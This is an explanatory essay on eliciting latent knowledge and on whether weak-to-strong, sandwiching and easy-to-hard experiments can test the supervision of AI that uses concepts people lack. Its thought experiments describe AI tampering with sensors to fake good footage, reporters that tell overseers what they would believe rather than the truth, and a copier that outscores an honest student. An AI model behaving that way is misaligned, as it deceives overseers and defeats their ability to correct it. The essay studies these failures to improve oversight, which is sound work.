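# Can today's experiments model the supervision of AI systems that use concepts people lack?

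## What it means for a machine to know something in concepts people lack

Supervising an AI system means judging what it does and using those judgements to train, correct or stop it. People supervise today's language models largely by rating their answers or checking them against results they already trust. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to give more answers like those that scored well. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers who expect AI systems to produce work that people can't judge are already studying the problem with experiments in which, for example, a weak model supervises a strong one, or non-experts supervise work that experts can check.

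The problem is harder to imitate in this way when a system uses concepts that no human has, because there is no expert to consult. Whether today's experiments have any bearing on such a system depends a good deal on what people are missing, and "concepts people lack" can cover several different situations.

### Concepts, words and ontologies

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. Knowledge here means information that helps with some task, and a unit of it contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, a person or machine that has the concept of a beak can use it to pick out beaks on birds.

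Under this definition, someone can have a concept without having a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and cosy feeling that often comes with company. English has no single word for it, though English speakers presumably know the feeling. They also added a new word to a language model's vocabulary to stand for the model's own notion of a good response, and they warn that people may be able to use such a word to refer to a machine's concept without understanding the concept.

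An ontology is the full set of concepts and relations that a person or system uses to model the world. Schut and colleagues picture what humans know and what a machine knows as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its trained network, which puts them in the overlap. The usual example of M−H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and according to Hewitt and colleagues nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it.

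The picture needs two qualifications. First, Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with familiar concepts as part of M−H, so something can belong there without involving any concept that people lack. Move 37 may be an example, if it combined ideas that Go players already had. Second, concepts may not have sharp edges as the circles do. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather say that it tracks a machine concept that overlaps with sentiment. They start from the premise, which they do not present as a finding, that most apparently shared concepts will differ on close inspection.

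### The SmartVault

The best-known treatment of the problem is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. In it, a building called the SmartVault uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so they train an AI model to help. This model, the predictor, takes in the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera will record if the vault carries those actions out. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to forecast their ratings, and a search procedure considers many action sequences and picks one whose footage should rate well.

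The search selects for good footage, but swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeding the camera a false picture, produces footage as good as stopping the thief does. Yet the predictor must somehow represent the swap, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera will record afterward. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that a model uses in its computation but does not necessarily report. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. Their informal criteria include that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking improves the model's performance.

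Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In the SmartVault, the owners add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's inferences about what is happening to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They might train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. People can answer the questions confidently in these cases, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The owners hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that nobody watching can follow.

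To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives the probabilities of its values given the values of the variables pointing to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the footage so far, computes probabilities for all the others, and uses them to predict the rest of the footage. People use a different net, with variables of their own, such as where the diamond is, whose values they infer from the footage and the actions.

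One possible reporter is the direct translator. It takes what the predictor has worked out and converts it into values for the human variables. In the report's example, the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with possible values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has no such variable. For each position (x, y, z) in space it has a variable whose value is whatever lies at that position. The translation is then a short procedure:

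1. Go through the positions and find those where the value is "diamond".
2. Check which of the human options those coordinates fall under.
3. Set the human variable to that option.

The answer is "inside the SmartVault" if the coordinates lie within the vault's walls and "out of the country" if they lie far away. The robber's pack takes more work because it moves and the translator has to find it among the same coordinates. The procedure doesn't use the camera's picture. When a thief has put a screen in front of the lens, the predictor's variables include a screen at one position and no diamond on the pedestal, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone.

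The other reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, draws the inferences a person would draw from them, and gives the answer that person would believe. When the screen is up, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Training on easy cases cannot separate the human simulator from the direct translator. In case *x*, the human simulator outputs *h*(*x*), the answer people give, while the direct translator outputs *t*(*x*), the true answer, at least where the predictor has understood what happened. The owners picked the training cases so that *h*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) in every one. Both reporters therefore match every label and have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't change this. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator copies the mistake, and training counts the direct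 translator's correct answer as an error. Christiano and colleagues also considered several penalties meant to favour the honest reporter, and found a possible way round each of them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. It defines an honest answer as the value that is most probable under the system's own model of the world. The paper proves that feedback on behaviour alone, even if it is faultless throughout training, may produce an "evaluation simulator", a system that answers whatever its evaluator would judge to be true. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will be an evaluation simulator. The result about faultless feedback applies to training methods that do not favour one equally capable system over another, and the theorem does not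 establish how far real training methods meet that condition.

The proof also helps show what missing concepts contribute, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers share all their variables. In one of their examples, a weather reporter has to say whether the sun was shining, using reports that record only temperature, rainfall and wind. Everybody has the concept of sunshine, so a reporter can tell people what they would believe, and escape notice in training, without any difference in ontology. The distinction is therefore used well beyond the vault example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models on several grades of oversight, still uses it to explain what ELK is.

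The problem of missing concepts arises when one tries to repair the training data. Suppose a person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows what she did, so she can correctly label cases that the watchers would get wrong, and her labels penalize a reporter that imitates the watchers. They don't penalize a better imitator, which draws every inference that human concepts allow and checks for each software flaw that any operator might have thought of. This reporter fails only when the vault's AI exploits something that human concepts do not contain.

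Christiano and colleagues then consider using AI assistants to speed up science, so that people develop new concepts. This helps only if people can acquire knowledge through explanation about as efficiently as a model acquires it through gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. They see no particular reason to expect this. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, might be much easier to train than a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best. But that model may have no variable for "diamond", in which case people who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to answer the question they began with.

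### How the two ontologies can differ

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on this problem for years before the SmartVault example, calling it ontology identification, and Christiano and colleagues credit them with seeing its importance first.

An ontology mismatch is a difference that makes the mapping hard to find or check. It can also make training favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator, over the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whose size does not depend on the predictor, while the translator has to contain the mapping, which grows as the two ontologies diverge. Past some point, simulating a person is the simpler task, and a training process biased towards simple solutions will favour the simulator.

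In the textbook mismatch, people and the AI describe the world at different physical levels. People think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI models the world as atoms and the void, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. The (x, y, z) example is of this kind. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful for illustration but unlikely in practice, and they suspect that ordinary science would do best on them, since scientists are practised at tracking how new structures give rise to old ones. Another reason not to rely on these cases is that people already have the concepts of an atom and a coordinate, so an AI that models the world in those terms has a different ontology from its owners but uses no concept they lack.

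An AI might also work at a more abstract level than people do. The report imagines a system that makes long-range predictions from alien principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. It could still predict quite well what individuals will say. This case is awkward for ELK because the system would produce fluent, accurate human sentences through a process that doesn't obviously represent the things those sentences are about.

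The paper's greatest concern is a different problem, "messy" mismatch, which it can describe only loosely. A model might have heuristics about how to think that can't be separated from its beliefs about the world, or it might reason over a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. The nearest real example in the paper is a large language model, inside which researchers recognise some structures but fail to recognise a great deal else. The paper acknowledges that such models may still think mostly in human concepts that nobody has located yet. It also leaves open whether ontology identification accounted for 50 per cent or 5 per cent of what remained hard about ELK.

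A recent result from chess is at least suggestive. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network of 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The drop means that human concepts are harder to find in the deeper layers, but we cannot tell from it what those layers contain instead.

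The word "concept" may also fit messy mismatch poorly. If a concept has to be a concise unit of knowledge that is separable from the rest, a tangle of correlations may not divide into concepts. "Concepts people lack" is then shorthand for knowledge that people lack the means to divide up, and a method that searches for one missing concept at a time could miss it.

### The question and the knowledge that settles it

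A child can ask "Is the diamond there?", but the knowledge needed to answer may lie outside the human ontology. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on the vault that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera system's memory, under conditions that look innocent, "based on physical principles a human doesn't understand".

They give numbers for a related case. A thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and some of the vault's actions have a property that people can see but would not recognise as significant, such as repeated access to one location in memory. Under the human model, an action with this property has a 1 per cent chance of being a real defence and a 1 per cent chance of tampering. Under the predictor's model, the chance of a real defence is the same but the chance of tampering is 49 per cent, because that model includes the mechanism connecting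 the property to tampering. If the footage then shows the diamond safely on its pedestal, a person reasoning from the human model would think a real defence and a trick equally likely, while under the predictor's model nearly all such footage results from a trick. The two models give different answers to a question that both can represent, even though the person has noticed the relevant clue.

All examples of this kind are incomplete. They leave out the physics behind the attack, because once a writer can explain how the attack works, people have the concept.

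In other cases, people have no way to state the question. The imagined theory of memes and sociology might sort societies into states that matter a great deal for what happens next but match no human concept. Nobody could ask which of these states a given city is in. Coining a word for the states, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend, would let people phrase the question, but they would not yet know what it meant.

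Both situations differ from the everyday one in which the supervisor lacks a concept that other people have. A guard who knows nothing about software cannot tell whether someone has hijacked the camera feed, but a security engineer can. Christiano and colleagues exclude this case from the SmartVault argument by treating all humans as sharing one net. They note that when people do understand different things, each person can label the cases he or she understands. "The human" in their argument therefore has something like everyone's pooled knowledge.

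| Situation | Can people state the question? | Who has the concepts that settle it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor lacks a concept that other people have | Yes | Some people, and perhaps the system | A guard asks whether the camera feed is genuine; a security engineer could recognise the break-in |
| The question is human, the knowledge behind the answer is not | Yes | Only the system | "Is the diamond there?", after an attack that uses physics unknown to anyone |
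| The question has no human statement | No | Only the system | Which of the states in an alien theory of society a city is in |

The claim that "only the system" has a concept needs a time limit. In ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, the human net includes everything people understand after AI assistants have helped them as far as a fixed computing budget allows. ARC expects that people could eventually understand the missing features with more time or more help. On this account, people lack a concept if they cannot acquire it with the time and help available, which is a weaker condition than its being beyond human comprehension. This also fits Hewitt and colleagues' concession that any machine concept may have a description in existing words, though perhaps a very long one, because people still lack the concept if nobody has written or read that description.

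The distinction between the table's last two rows matters because a translator can help with only one of them. ARC assumes that some mapping exists from the predictor's net to the human one, on the grounds that both nets reflect the same underlying reality. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formalizes this assumption as a linear map from the features in a model's ontology to the features in a person's. Such a map can provide an answer about the diamond however strange the model's reasoning is. But it can only provide values for variables that the human ontology already has, so anything without a counterpart there is lost.

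Christiano and colleagues accept that loss and limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to people and have an unambiguous answer. If important events lie wholly outside human understanding, they are content for the AI to attribute those events to chance, or to report that something people can't understand has happened.

One of their examples shows how fine the distinction can be. Tiny machines have got into Bob's brain and steer his neurons. Alice asks him for a random number between one and ten, and he says seven. People have no explanation for why he said seven other than randomness, so "chance" is an acceptable answer, even though the machines determined the number. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would explain this by saying that Bob learned the fact and remembers it. If a machine has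 replaced the part of his brain that does the remembering, then "because he learned it in school" is plainly false, and an honest reporter must not say it. The hidden machinery is much the same in both exchanges, but a human question can bring it to light only when people already had a belief that the machinery makes false.

Human questions can also fail when they use a concept that people have and the machine lacks. Suppose the overseers think that bad air, or miasma, causes influenza, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes if the guests caught influenza, because the word corresponded to something real, and no if someone poisoned them. They admit that the human idea isn't detailed enough to make either answer clearly right. Friedl and colleagues leave the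 problem out of their proof, but their list of open problems asks what an honest answer would be when a question concerns a variable that maps to nothing in the system's model of the world.

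## The three experimental setups and where their correct answers come from

Researchers can't stage the attack on the SmartVault that relies on physics unknown to anyone, so they run proxy setups, experiments in which something available today stands in for people supervising a superhuman system. A proxy setup needs a supervisor who falls short in some way, a model that might do better than its supervisor, and an answer key, which experimenters use to score the result. When the question is about concepts people lack, the answer key matters at least as much as the supervisor's shortcomings, because whoever or whatever produced it had to be able to find the right answers.

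### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and had it train a much larger one. The title is their name for what happens when the larger model ends up better at the task than the model that labelled its training data. The work came from OpenAI, and all the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, with the largest using about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. For a typical language task the procedure was:

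1. Fine-tune a small model on half of the dataset, using the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it can do. Its score is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

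PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student gets 75 per cent. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 50 per cent. It would be zero if the student only matched its supervisor, and 100 per cent if the student reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

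A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues point out that plain training should produce such a student if the data never ran out, since it would learn to predict every label, including the wrong ones. This student is the human simulator from the SmartVault with a small model in the human's place. A student might do better because pretraining may already have given the large model a good representation of the task. The labels would then only have to indicate which of the model's representations to use.

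The experiments covered 22 language datasets, a collection of chess puzzles and a reward modelling task. The language datasets include yes-or-no questions about a passage, science questions, moral judgements and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into two-way choices, so guessing scores 50 per cent. In reward modelling, the model sees two replies to a user and predicts which one a human rater preferred. OpenAI used this kind of data to train ChatGPT.

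The language results were the best. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It helped less, and sometimes hurt, when the two models were close in size.

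On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. It improved when training went in stages, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. Extra training on the conversations, without the raters' preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points. No method worked well on all three kinds of task.

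PGR can overstate how well a method works, because it measures improvement over the weak supervisor, and a large model may beat that supervisor without any fine-tuning. This happened in the chess experiments, where some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model prompted for a move without fine-tuning. Supervision had made those students worse, which a positive PGR would not show.

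Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup is probably easier than the real problem, one of which they call imitation saliency. Salience is how prominently a model represents a concept, and so how readily training picks that concept out. A future system trained on enormous amounts of human writing will probably represent very prominently what people would think and say. If people then train it on their own judgements, it could easily learn to predict what a person would say. GPT-4's training gave it no comparable exposure to the errors of a GPT-2-sized model. This made it unusually hard for GPT-4 to learn to imitate its supervisor, and larger students did copy fewer of their supervisors' errors.

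The other is pretraining leakage. Models in the GPT-4 family learned from text written by people who could do most of these tasks, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the text contained, in some form, simple science questions like those in their test. The weak labels were drawing out an ability that people had already demonstrated in the student's training text. A superhuman system might acquire its most important knowledge without human demonstrations, for example by reinforcement learning, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. One side experiment with image models avoided this problem by using a student pretrained without classification labels, and the student still outperformed its supervisor.

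Leakage is directly relevant to concepts people lack. If nobody has a concept, nobody has explained it in the pretraining text, so a student that benefits from such explanations has an easier task than the system it stands in for. Imitation saliency is a separate worry that would remain even if people and the system shared every concept, as Friedl and colleagues' sunshine example illustrated.

The researchers used the correct answers to train the weak supervisor, set the ceiling and score the final test. They also checked their methods against these answers repeatedly during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks aside until later. They acknowledge that no such answers will be available for tasks that people cannot evaluate. The weak supervisor is therefore an odd stand-in for a person who lacks a concept, because although it performs poorly, it learned what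 it knows of the task from thousands of correct examples.

People wrote or judged the examples in the language datasets. The science questions, for instance, came from crowdworkers. In reward modelling, the correct answer is whichever reply the raters preferred. A student that noticed an error the rater had missed, and so chose the other reply, would be marked wrong. Predicting what people would say is therefore correct by definition in this task, although it is the wrong answer in the SmartVault.

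### An engine supplied the chess answers

The chess puzzles are an exception among the weak-to-strong experiments, because their correct answers come from a chess engine rather than human labels. Burns and colleagues took the puzzles from *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), which trained recurrent networks on easier puzzles and tested them on harder ones. According to *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), the free chess site Lichess ran the engine Stockfish on 200 million of its users' games to find positions with a unique best move. The move Stockfish found is the correct answer.

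Stockfish is much stronger than any human player, but the way Lichess builds its puzzles makes it unlikely that the engine's solutions include moves nobody understands. Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* promises puzzles with "a single, crystal-clear solution", which should exclude most positions where the engine prefers one quiet move to another for reasons no player could give. People attempt the puzzles about three million times a day. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, and the puzzle's difficulty rating settles as some players solve it and others fail. Software and users also tag each puzzle with themes, such as forks, so that players can practise a particular idea.

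Burns and colleagues print two examples. In the easy one, rated 695, Black gives up the queen for a rook on White's back rank. If White's bishop takes the queen, Black's remaining rook moves to the same rank and delivers checkmate. Beginners' books teach this pattern. The other example is rated 2,253, and a player with the same rating would be expected to solve it about half the time.

A person can choose the same move as the engine for different reasons. Stockfish compares millions of positions, while a person may recognize a familiar pattern. Even so, people can find these answers and check that they work. The puzzles have a non-human answer key, but Lichess did not select them for containing anything beyond human understanding. An answer key that went beyond human understanding would need positions that the engine gets right and no player can explain.

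The chess task also has less pretraining leakage than the science questions. The GPT-4 training data included chess games by fairly strong players, but the moves they played were often not the best ones. The weaker chess results could be due to this or to other differences between the tasks, such as the model having to write out a move instead of choosing between two labels, as in the language tasks. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

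### Sandwiching

Sandwiching returns to human supervisors. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, proposed it in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first attempt at it, made at the AI company Anthropic. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model, but they may not consult experts or read anything experts have written on the subject. Experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end.

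Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with medical advice. A language model has been trained on a great deal of medical research, along with outdated research and social media posts about health. A group with no medical training would try to get the model to give only good advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. They would have to decide for themselves when their method was trustworthy, and doctors would then tell them whether they were right. If such groups reliably succeeded on their first attempt, we would have some reason to trust the same methods where no expert could check the outcome.

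The actual experiment used multiple-choice questions from two published datasets and a language model with 52 billion parameters. Participants could question the model in a chat window but could not retrain it. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and the experimenters allowed five minutes per question. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The experimenters judged the answers against the datasets' published labels instead of asking experts.

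| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates; no time limit for QuALITY) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, by about ten points or more. Only five people worked on each dataset, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each because that person scored far above the rest without help and so didn't qualify as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor of a superhuman system could not. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the group's combined vote on an MMLU question was as certain as the scale allowed, the answer was right 81 per cent of the time.

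The supervisor lacks something different in each dataset. With MMLU, participants often lacked a concept that a specialist has. Several found it useful to ask the model to define the terms in a question before asking about the question itself, which gave them some of the missing knowledge in ordinary words. With QuALITY, they lacked only time. One participant's most reliable strategy was to have the model quote the passage containing the answer, so that the participant could read and judge it. This works because the participant can already understand anything the model might quote. In both cases, the supervisor lacks something that other people have. The design requires this, since experts have to make up the top of the sandwich.

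### When the model outscores the experts

That requirement has become harder to meet. In 2022 the model's best score on MMLU was 24 points below the estimated score for experts. Frontier models now match or exceed experts on question sets of this kind, including GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that experts get at most 72 per cent of GPQA's questions right, and notes that people who have or are studying for a doctorate can miss as many as 40 per cent on some physics problems.

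Experimenters running a sandwiching study on these questions can no longer use experts' performance as the upper limit for a frontier model. They could use an older or smaller model that experts still outperform, but it would be less like the systems that prompted the worry. Or they could look for tasks where experts are still ahead, and expect to repeat the search as models improve.

Still, outscoring the experts does not show that a model has concepts they lack. Someone wrote each GPQA question and knew the answer, and the experts who scored 72 per cent or less were answering questions that other people had written. A model can beat them by knowing a little more about each of many specialities, or by making fewer slips, and it gains marks only for agreeing with answers that people had already given. It would not have outscored "the human" as Christiano and colleagues use the term, with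 everyone's knowledge pooled. If a model did know something that none of these people knew, it could not earn marks for it.

Without the experts, experimenters can still use the published labels to test whether non-experts with a model reach the recorded answers. This remains informative about supervisors who know less than other people do. But in Cotra's original design, the experts could also judge whether an unexpected answer was good, which experimenters cannot do with only a list of correct letters.

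### Easy-to-hard generalization

Easy-to-hard generalization is the most direct laboratory version of the plan for training the SmartVault's reporter. People supervise a model only on problems they can label reliably, and the experimenters test it on harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this setup with that of Burns and colleagues, whose weak supervisor gives unreliable labels on the hard problems themselves.

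Hase and colleagues compared three versions of the same language model on hard questions. One had learned from easy questions with their answers, one from hard questions with their answers, and one had received no examples. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, is the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data provides:

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

The researchers defined "hard" in seven ways, including by school grade, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps and how well weaker models performed. The questions ranged from third-grade science to university mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, and included arithmetic word problems and trivia that requires several facts. In some tests, the researchers gave the model only eight or ten worked examples in its prompt. In others, they used only 160 examples to fine-tune it or fit a simple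 classifier to its internal states.

Easy data usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the benefit. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 did about as well on university questions when the examples in its prompt were high-school questions as when they were university questions. Easy data recovered less when the gap in difficulty was wider. On university questions, eighth-grade science questions recovered 74 per cent of the benefit and third-grade questions 57 per cent. Easy data could even work better than hard data when the hard labels were unreliable. In one test, where the hard labels were wrong twice as often as the easy ones, training on easy questions gave better results once a tenth of the easy labels were wrong.

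PGR counts what the large model could already do as a gain from supervision. The supervision gap avoids this by starting from the large model's score without supervision. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the large model scores 74 per cent without supervision and 76 per cent with it, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. PGR is then 16/20, or 80 per cent. Starting from the large model's unsupervised score instead gives 2/6, or 33 per cent.

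Hase and colleagues need correct labels to score the hard questions, so they can use only datasets that people have labelled reliably. They warn that their results may not carry over to questions such as unsolved scientific ones, where almost no amount of human effort would produce an accurate label. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining, in which case part of the apparent generalization would be memorization. Such exposure would be a more literal form of the leakage that Burns and colleagues describe.

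Sun and colleagues looked for a stronger effect in judging answers. Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, so a model that learns to judge solutions to easy problems may still judge well on harder ones. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained an evaluator on the easy problems. This model scores a solution, in most cases by predicting whether each step is correct. They then applied it to problems of all levels in two ways. In one, a second model wrote many solutions to a problem, and they used the evaluator's scores to weight a vote among the final answers. In the other, they used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

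A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5 per cent of a 500-problem test set when its answer was chosen by a vote among 1,024 solutions per problem, weighted by the evaluator. A majority vote among 256 solutions, without an evaluator, had reached at most 46 per cent for models of that size trained on the same easy levels. The weighted vote had a greater advantage on harder problems, as one would hope if the evaluator's judgement carried over. The method also worked on programming problems. When an evaluator trained on introductory exercises chose among 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model, the model fully solved 10.7 per cent of interview-level problems, compared with 6 per cent when it gave a single answer.

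The reinforcement learning result is less impressive than its headline figure suggests. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 34 per cent on the whole test set, just above the 33 per cent of an earlier model trained on all five levels. Most of the improvement came on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent. On the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, it rose from 14.9 to 16 per cent. The published percentages imply that the test has about 260 such problems, so the model solved about three more of them than before. Training on a different set of easy solutions raised accuracy on hard problems somewhat more, from 12.2 to 14.9 per cent, but from a lower starting point.

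"Human supervision" is also a loose description of the training data. GPT-4 wrote the worked solutions in one of the two training sets, and ChatGPT wrote those in the other. People marked each step as right or wrong in one set, and an automatic procedure estimated the marks in the other. Machines therefore provided much of the supervision even on easy problems. Testing is simpler, since a program compares each final answer with the recorded one. Sun and colleagues say their design simulates having many solved problems alongside famous unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, but all the problems in their test set have known answers.

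Some easy-to-hard tests don't use human answers. Besides the chess puzzles, the collection by Schwarzschild and colleagues includes mazes of increasing size and strings of zeros and ones. A search algorithm marks the shortest path through each maze. For each string, a program calculates running totals and records whether each is odd or even. The longest strings have 512 digits, and the program can label any number of them. No person wrote these labels, but the concepts behind them are familiar, and anyone who understands what a path or an odd number is can see why the labels are correct.

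### The answer keys compared

The last column of the table below shows whether anyone has the concept the test tries to bring out. The supervisor may well lack it.

| Setup and task | Supervisor | Source of the answers | Does any person have the target concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong: language datasets | Small model trained on correct answers | People who wrote or judged the examples | Yes |
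| Weak-to-strong: reward modelling | Small model trained on raters' choices | The raters' choices | Yes; the target is what people prefer |
| Weak-to-strong: chess puzzles | Small model trained on the engine's moves | Stockfish | Probably, since players solve the puzzles and name their themes |
| Sandwiching: MMLU | Non-experts with a model's help | Published exam answers | Yes, specialists do |
| Sandwiching: QuALITY | Readers with five minutes and a model's help | People who had time to read the story | Yes, including the supervisors |
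| Easy-to-hard: science, arithmetic and trivia questions | Correct answers to easy questions | Published answers to hard questions | Yes |
| Easy-to-hard: competition mathematics | Evaluator trained on easy problems, partly with machine-written solutions | Published answers to the problems | Yes |
| Easy-to-hard: mazes and strings of digits | Correct answers to small examples | A program | Yes |

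## The view that no test scored by human labels can contain the missing case

In every row of that table, somebody has, or probably has, the concept that the test is meant to elicit. A sceptic can argue that any dataset labelled by people would have this limit, because people can put only what they know into an answer key. An experiment that relies on their answers therefore cannot include a case that depends on something nobody knows. Larger models and better training methods would not remove this limit.

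### The argument from the answer key

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. To score a method, experimenters compare its answers with an answer key.
2. If people wrote the key, every answer in it rests on distinctions that some person can draw.
3. A method therefore earns marks only by agreeing with answers that people reached through concepts they have.
4. A high score is evidence that the method brings out knowledge of that kind. It is no evidence, either way, about knowledge that depends on concepts people lack.
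5. In the case at the centre of ELK, getting the answer right takes a concept people lack. No experiment with a human key contains that case.

The argument applies even to ordinary questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. If someone steals it using physics unknown to anyone and the footage still shows it in place, a human labeller will write "yes", and the answer key will contain a mistake that nobody can find. If the labeller hesitates, the experimenters may drop the case, which also leaves the key without a correct answer for it.

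In an invented example, engineers have 1,000 designs for a turbine blade and want to know which blades will crack within ten years. Their theory of metal fatigue is right about 940 designs. It is wrong about the other 60, where cracking depends on a variable that only a machine tracks. The engineers don't know that any of the theory's answers are wrong. They use it to label all 1,000 designs, then score two students against those labels. One student, the copier, has learned to predict what the engineers would say. The other, the honest student, reports the machine's results and is right about every blade.

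The copier matches all 1,000 labels and scores 100 per cent. The honest student disagrees with the engineers about the 60 and scores 94 per cent. If the weak supervisor matches 70 per cent of the labels and the ceiling is 100 per cent, the share of the gap that each student recovers is:

Copier: (100 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 1.0

Honest student: (94 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.8

Researchers who chose between training methods by PGR would pick the one that produced the copier. If they instead left the 60 designs out of the test, perhaps because the engineers argued about them, both students would match every remaining label and get the same score.

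The two students also tie if the engineers have no view about the 60 and toss a coin for each. Neither student can learn to predict the tosses, so each will match about half of those labels. The honest student scores lower than the copier only when the engineers' mistakes follow a pattern that the copier can learn. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under the same condition, every fully capable system will simulate its evaluator.

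| What the experimenters score against | Copier | Honest student |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' labels for all 1,000 blades | 100% | 94% |
| Their labels for the 940 they get right | 100% | 100% |
| Labels for all 1,000, with coin tosses for the 60 | about 97% | about 97% |
| What the blades actually do | 94% | 100% |

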